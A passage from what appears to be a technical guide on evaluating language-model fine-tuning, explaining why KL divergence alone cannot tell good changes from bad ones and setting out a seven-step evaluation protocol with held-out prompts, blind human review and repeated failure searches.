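A large divergence on text unrelated to the training is a useful warning, but it does not show whether the change is good or bad. If the original model chose equally often between matplotlib and quickplot, and the new model chooses matplotlib 95% of the time, the divergence is about 0.49. It would be the same if the new model chose quickplot 95% of the time. Spracklen and colleagues count a larger divergence on package questions as better in their results table, but a model that had started to invent different names could also score well.

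KL divergence can also be low when a change is harmful. Suppose the original model recommended a useful library 5% of the time, and the new one never does but keeps the relative frequencies of its other recommendations. The divergence is only about 0.05, because outputs that the new model no longer produces add nothing to the sum. Averaging over long texts can also hide a large change in a few important words. KL divergence is therefore best used to decide where to look for side effects, with task scores and human review used to determine what has changed.

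### A minimal evaluation protocol

1. **Separate the prompts before training.** Divide the seeds into training, validation and final test sets, and keep every wording of a seed in the same set. Add a random sample of real prompts if one is available.
2. **Fix the measures.** Define a failure, choose the main failure rate and set the largest acceptable loss on general tests.
3. **Make all choices on the validation set.** This includes the settings, the stopping point and the checkpoint, for every method in the comparison.
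4. **Take fresh samples.** Once training is over, run the original and final models on the same test prompts, with the same settings and number of samples. Do not reuse the outputs that led to a prompt's selection.
5. **Check the checker.** Have people review the flagged outputs and a random sample of the accepted ones from both models, without knowing which model wrote them or what the checker decided.
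6. **Report the results separately.** Give failure rates for searched prompts, new seeds and real prompts, along with correct answers, refusals and general test scores. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole seeds, since different wordings of a seed are related.
7. **Search again.** Run a new search on the final model and inspect its failures by hand, including the kinds that the original checker could not detect.
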